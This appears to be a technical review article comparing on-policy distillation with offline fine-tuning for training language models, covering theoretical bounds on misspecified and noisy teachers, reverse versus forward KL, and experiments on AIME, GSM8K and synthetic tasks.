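- The teacher reads it once and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
- Each token gets a score, log p_teacher − log p_student.
- Training raises the probability of tokens with high scores and lowers that of tokens with low ones.

If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.9 instead, the score is +0.6. This method gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers gives one reward for a whole response.

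In one example, the student had to say how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

Thinking Machines also reports results from the Qwen3 team, which started with a fine-tuned model that solved 55.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

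In its own experiment, Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on the same test. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised this to 70%. The company extrapolated from the earlier trend and estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation would use about one-ninth of the computation, or one-thirtieth if generating the teacher's demonstrations is included. However, the test has only 30 problems, and nobody ran the longer fine-tuning.

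The method also relied on fine-tuning to get started. A student gets no feedback on tokens it never writes, so demonstrations can teach it new facts or phrases that on-policy distillation can't easily teach.

Foster and colleagues' theorem for the log loss makes these gains puzzling. It shows that if the student can represent the teacher, interaction can't improve on fixed demonstrations in the worst case, so compounding error alone doesn't explain why a student should learn better from its own text.

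### A teacher the student can't copy

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains from online imitation learning to misspecification. To test this, they first needed teachers that their students could certainly represent, so they improved a model with reinforcement learning and used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model.

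The experiments used three sets of problems. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and DeepScaleR contains harder maths problems. On all three, fine-tuning matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train.

Fine-tuning fell well short when the demonstrations came from outside the student's model family. For GSM8K, they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The student's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell by more than two points, compared with at most half a point when it copied the teacher from its own family.

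This experiment shows that the source of the demonstrations matters, but misspecification may not be the only reason. A teacher made by lightly retraining the student's own starting model is close to that model, which could make it easier to copy. The experiment also didn't apply on-policy distillation to the outside teachers, so the claim that it would have done better with them depends on evidence from other work.

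Zhang and colleagues also proved that misspecification can hurt an offline learner even when the horizon is 1, meaning that a whole response counts as one action. Suppose there are 1,000 types of problem, and the student has two methods for each type, only one of which works. The teacher is always right, but 99% of its responses use a shortcut that the student can't carry out. The other 1% use the method that works for the student.

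With 10,000 demonstrations, there are about ten for each type. The chance that none of the ten shows a method the student can use is about 90%. The student then has to guess, so it fails on about 45% of problems. In general, the worst-case loss of any method that learns only from such samples is at least of order

min( 1, C · log|Π| / n )

where C is the largest ratio between the probability that the best student gives a response and the probability that the teacher gives it. Here C is 100. In the realizable case, the best student can be the teacher itself, and C is 1.

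The task is much easier for a student that can query the teacher. The student writes an answer with one of its two methods and receives the probability that the teacher would write that answer. This probability is 1% for the working method and 0 for the other, so one query is enough for each type of problem.

### When is the teacher's feedback useful?

Querying helps only if the teacher's probabilities favour responses that earn reward. Zhang and colleagues write the teacher's score for a response as

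score = α · reward + other preferences

where α measures how strongly the score depends on the reward. Suppose that, among students within x of the best average score, none gains more than δ over the best student from the other preferences. Any such student then loses at most (x + δ)/α of reward.

The teacher's other preferences may be harmless, either because they are small or because the student can't act on them. For example, a teacher may prefer short solutions, but if every successful student needs long ones, this preference doesn't change which student looks best.

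The policy class affects how much reward a student earns by minimising reverse KL. Suppose an action is a point on a plane and earns a reward if it lies above the horizontal axis. The teacher's actions are scattered around (−2, 2). If the student can centre its actions anywhere on the vertical axis, minimising reverse KL puts the centre at (0, 2), and 97.7% of its actions earn the reward. If the centre has to lie on the diagonal through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), minimising reverse KL puts it at (0, 0), and only half of the actions earn the reward. Neither student can copy the teacher, but only the second has to give up reward to get closer to the teacher's horizontal position, which has no effect on reward.

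In a test with real models, the same small student learned from two teachers, each with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one and to 27.1% with the other. The estimated bound was lower for the teacher that produced the larger gain, as the theory predicts. However, estimating the bound required knowing which of the students' answers were correct, so it can explain the difference afterwards but can't yet be used to choose a teacher in advance.

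*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two more practical conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The student and the teacher should reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student hasn't seen in training, not just a higher test score.

A student model doesn't always need to imitate its teacher closely to reach similar accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student that had learned from it. Based on response lengths alone, the total variation distance between the two models' output distributions was at least 30%, out of a maximum of 100%, yet their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

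### A teacher that makes mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer a different explanation that applies even if the student can represent the ideal policy. They suppose the teacher follows this policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The noisy actions become part of the demonstration, but the student's goal is to match the ideal policy.

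If each step has a 5% chance of being noisy, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no noisy step. At 20%, about one in five billion do. If one error makes the rest of a solution meaningless, most demonstrations contain little information about what the ideal teacher would have done in the later steps.

Their offline method is maximum likelihood with the noise built into the model. Even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution, the bound on its squared Hellinger distance from the ideal teacher is of order

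(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

The number κ limits how much more probable the noise can make an action than the policies do, and it can be set to 1 when the policies are deterministic. With κ = 1 and H = 100, the factor multiplying log(|Π|/δ)/n is about 200 at η = 0.05 and about 9 billion at η = 0.2. Sriraman and colleagues proved that no offline method can avoid exponential growth with the horizon in the worst case.

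An interactive learner avoids this because it writes the text itself. The teacher's reply at step 50 may be wrong, but its earlier errors haven't changed the text it is replying to. The learner can therefore estimate the ideal action from repeated noisy replies.

The general algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every policy in the class. In each round, it generates a response from the weighted mixture, queries the noisy teacher for a token at every point, and gives more weight to policies that predict those tokens well. A second algorithm, NAILGUN, generates the mixture's most probable token at each point. It doesn't require knowledge of the noise, but it assumes that the ideal teacher is deterministic and that the noise is low enough and spread over many tokens.

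The table compares the bounds for 100 steps, a million policies and a target squared distance of 0.1. It leaves out constants and the small effect of δ, and assumes that noise rarely favours any particular token:

| Noise rate η | Offline demonstrations | Rounds of NAIL | Rounds of NAILGUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27,000 | 15 million | 150 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 trillion | 22 million | 220 |

NAIL's bound grows only with the square of the horizon H, but at 5% noise it is still far larger than the offline bound. The offline bound's exponential penalty makes it larger than NAIL's only when ηH, the noise rate times the horizon, is well above 1. At lower noise, the case for interaction depends on NAILGUN's stronger assumptions.

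### Experiments with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on a task where the model adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes each running total. For 5, 4 and 6, it should write 5, 2 and 1. In the noisy version, the teacher had a 20% chance of writing a random digit at each step, and after its first wrong digit, all later digits were random. Only about 0.3% of demonstrations were correct throughout.

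Fine-tuned models learned fastest when the teacher was clean, as Foster and colleagues' theorem would suggest, but they learned nothing from the noisy teacher, even after more than a million demonstrations.

Standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing from the noisy teacher, with either forward or reverse KL. Only simplified versions of NAIL worked, trained by ordinary gradient descent, with the student always writing its most probable token. Standard distillation samples tokens from the student's probabilities, so the student often made an error, after which the teacher's replies were useless. A little randomness in the student's token choices did no harm, but a lot made learning much worse.

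The noise in this task was deliberately severe. In milder versions, a small amount of noise sometimes helped fine-tuning, perhaps because it exposed the student to unusual states. Disturbing a robot during demonstrations has a similar benefit, but the robot's dataset records the action the expert intended, while a noisy text records the error itself.

The team also used GSM8K, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The clean teacher wrote at its normal level of randomness and solved 60% of the problems. The team made the noisy teacher by flattening its token probabilities so much that it often wrote gibberish and solved none of the problems.

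With the clean teacher, every on-policy method clearly beat fine-tuning, and those using forward KL did best, at about 40%. With the noisy teacher, only the methods in which the student generated its most probable tokens improved on the student's starting score of 9%. The noise flattens the teacher's probabilities but keeps their order, so the teacher's scores can remain informative even when the text it generates is useless. This noise differs from the occasional errors considered in the theory.

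The student was much smaller than the teacher, so the advantage with the clean teacher could have come from misspecification instead of noise.

### Minimising reverse KL with the teacher's text

Reverse KL is an average over the student's responses, so it seems to require text that the student wrote. Liu and colleagues proved that it doesn't. If the teacher reveals its full next-token probabilities, a learner can choose the policy that minimises

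(1/n) · Σᵢ min( 1, Σₕ KL( π(· | sᵢₕ) ‖ π*(· | sᵢₕ) ) )

where the states sᵢₕ come from the teacher's demonstrations. This is ERM with a different loss. It adds up the reverse KL at each step of a demonstration and caps the total at 1.

The cap on total error makes it possible to use the teacher's states. While the total is small, the student and the teacher still make similar choices and tend to reach similar text. Once they diverge, the teacher's text may contain states the student would never reach, and a large error there shouldn't count against the student. Without the cap, a few such demonstrations can rule out a good student.

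With high probability, the learner's reverse KL is at most of order

B · ( lowest reverse KL in Π + log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here B limits how much a policy's divergence can be concentrated in a few responses. More exactly, the mean square of the total divergence per response is at most B times the mean of that total. B can grow with the length of the response, so this bound may depend on the horizon.

Liu and colleagues proved that interaction can't improve the order of either term while keeping the best possible rate. Their interactive algorithm reaches the same bound, but common on-policy objectives can do far worse. These objectives evaluate a good policy partly on states that only a bad policy reaches, as in the earlier side-road example.

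Interaction can be a disadvantage if the student sees only the teacher's probability for the token it wrote, as in Thinking Machines' recipe. Suppose the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one of 1,000 tokens, and the student has no information about which one. Trying the tokens in random order would take about 500 attempts on average, while a single demonstration would show the right one. Liu and colleagues proved that this limited feedback can multiply the data an interactive learner needs by nearly the number of possible tokens, unless the policy class is small or the teacher's probabilities are never very low. The penalty should be much smaller in practice, because a pretrained student usually gives plausible tokens higher probability already.

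### Combining several teachers

Forward and reverse KL also lead to different results when a student has more than one teacher. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) can count the starting model as one of the teachers, because training often penalises large changes from it. If the teachers have equal weights, the best student under forward KL gives each response the arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities, while the best student under reverse KL gives it their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

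Suppose there are two possible responses and four teachers. One teacher gives the correct response a probability of 99%, and the other three give it 50%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 62%. Reverse KL instead leads to the rescaled geometric mean, which is 76%, so it keeps more of the confident teacher's knowledge. This may help explain why on-policy distillation tends to forget less than fine-tuning.

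A confidently wrong teacher has the opposite effect. If one teacher assigns the correct response a probability of 99% and another assigns it one in a million, the arithmetic mean is about 50%, but the rescaled geometric mean is about 1%.

Di and colleagues also found that reverse KL can favour a wrong start to a long response. Before rescaling, the geometric mean of two different distributions sums to less than 1, and these sums multiply over the steps of the response. Suppose the teachers' geometric mean favours the right first token over a wrong one by three to one. If the teachers' distributions differ slightly after the right token, so that each later step contributes a factor of 0.95, the right start loses more than 99% of its weight after 100 steps. If their distributions are identical after the wrong token, that start loses no weight, and the student will choose it about 98% of the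 time.

When there is only one teacher, the student can represent it, and nothing ties the student to its starting point, both divergences have the same minimum, so the choice between them can't explain a difference between the methods.

### How much of its own text does a student need?

On-policy distillation normally generates complete new responses throughout training, which is slow. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, trained students on only the beginning of each response and then tested them on complete ones. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, for two pairs of models with about 1.5 billion parameters each:

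| Share of the maximum length used in training | First pair | Training time | Second pair | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.8% | 29.7 hours | 73.0% | 39.6 hours |
| 25% | 55.0% | 10.2 hours | 73.9% | 10.4 hours |
| 10% | 53.3% | 5.3 hours | 74.1% | 5.2 hours |

Removing most of a long response made little difference, so the main benefit probably doesn't come from learning to recover from errors late in the response. The team suggests that the teacher's feedback becomes less reliable later in the response because the student's text has moved away from anything the teacher would write.

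The same problem affects how a method assigns credit. A method that minimises the reverse KL of whole responses should credit each token with its own score plus the scores of all later tokens, because each token affects the ones after it. But if the noise in each score grows in proportion to its position, the mean squared error in the first token's total grows with the cube of the response's length. Using only the token's own score avoids this but ignores its effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines also used only the token's own score, and found that including later scores didn't help.

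The student may not need to generate new responses during training either. Zhang and Gai's team proved a guarantee for an algorithm that uses only responses from the starting model, each scored once by the teacher. The amount of data it needs depends on how often the starting model produces good responses. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that training on a fixed set of student responses often works better than generating new ones, and argues that generating new ones should be a design choice, not the default.

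Another compromise is to give longer corrections. Token-by-token feedback can mark errors in a bad solution without showing a complete repair. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses corrections that cover a whole step of the student's solution. The method approaches either fine-tuning or on-policy distillation, depending on the length of a step, and it outperformed both on reasoning and agent tasks.

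### Which results conflict?

Most of the theorems are compatible, because they assume different things:

| | Can the student represent the teacher? | What the offline learner receives | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | The teacher's responses | Earn as much reward as the best student |
| Sriraman and colleagues | Yes, without the noise | Responses containing errors | Match the teacher without its errors |
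| Liu and colleagues | Not necessarily | The teacher's responses and probabilities | Get close to the teacher as it is |

Liu and colleagues' offline guarantee doesn't apply to the example with 1,000 types of problem, so the two don't conflict. The guarantee requires every policy in the class to have a finite reverse KL, but the teacher in that example never uses the method that fails, so any student that ever uses it has an infinite reverse KL. The guarantee is also consistent with the exponential penalty for noisy demonstrations, since a student that gets close to a noisy teacher will reproduce its errors.

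The experiments conflict on whether on-policy distillation still beats fine-tuning when the teacher has the same architecture as the student and was trained with reinforcement learning. Sriraman and colleagues say it does, citing Thinking Machines among others. Zhang and colleagues tested such teachers and found no advantage.

Thinking Machines' result is weak evidence here because its two methods had different teachers. The fine-tuning data came from QwQ-32B, and the teacher for on-policy distillation was Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues used the same teacher for both methods, so their comparison is more informative, although their teachers may have been unusually easy to copy. A better test would give every method the same teacher and vary the student's size and the teacher's error rate separately.
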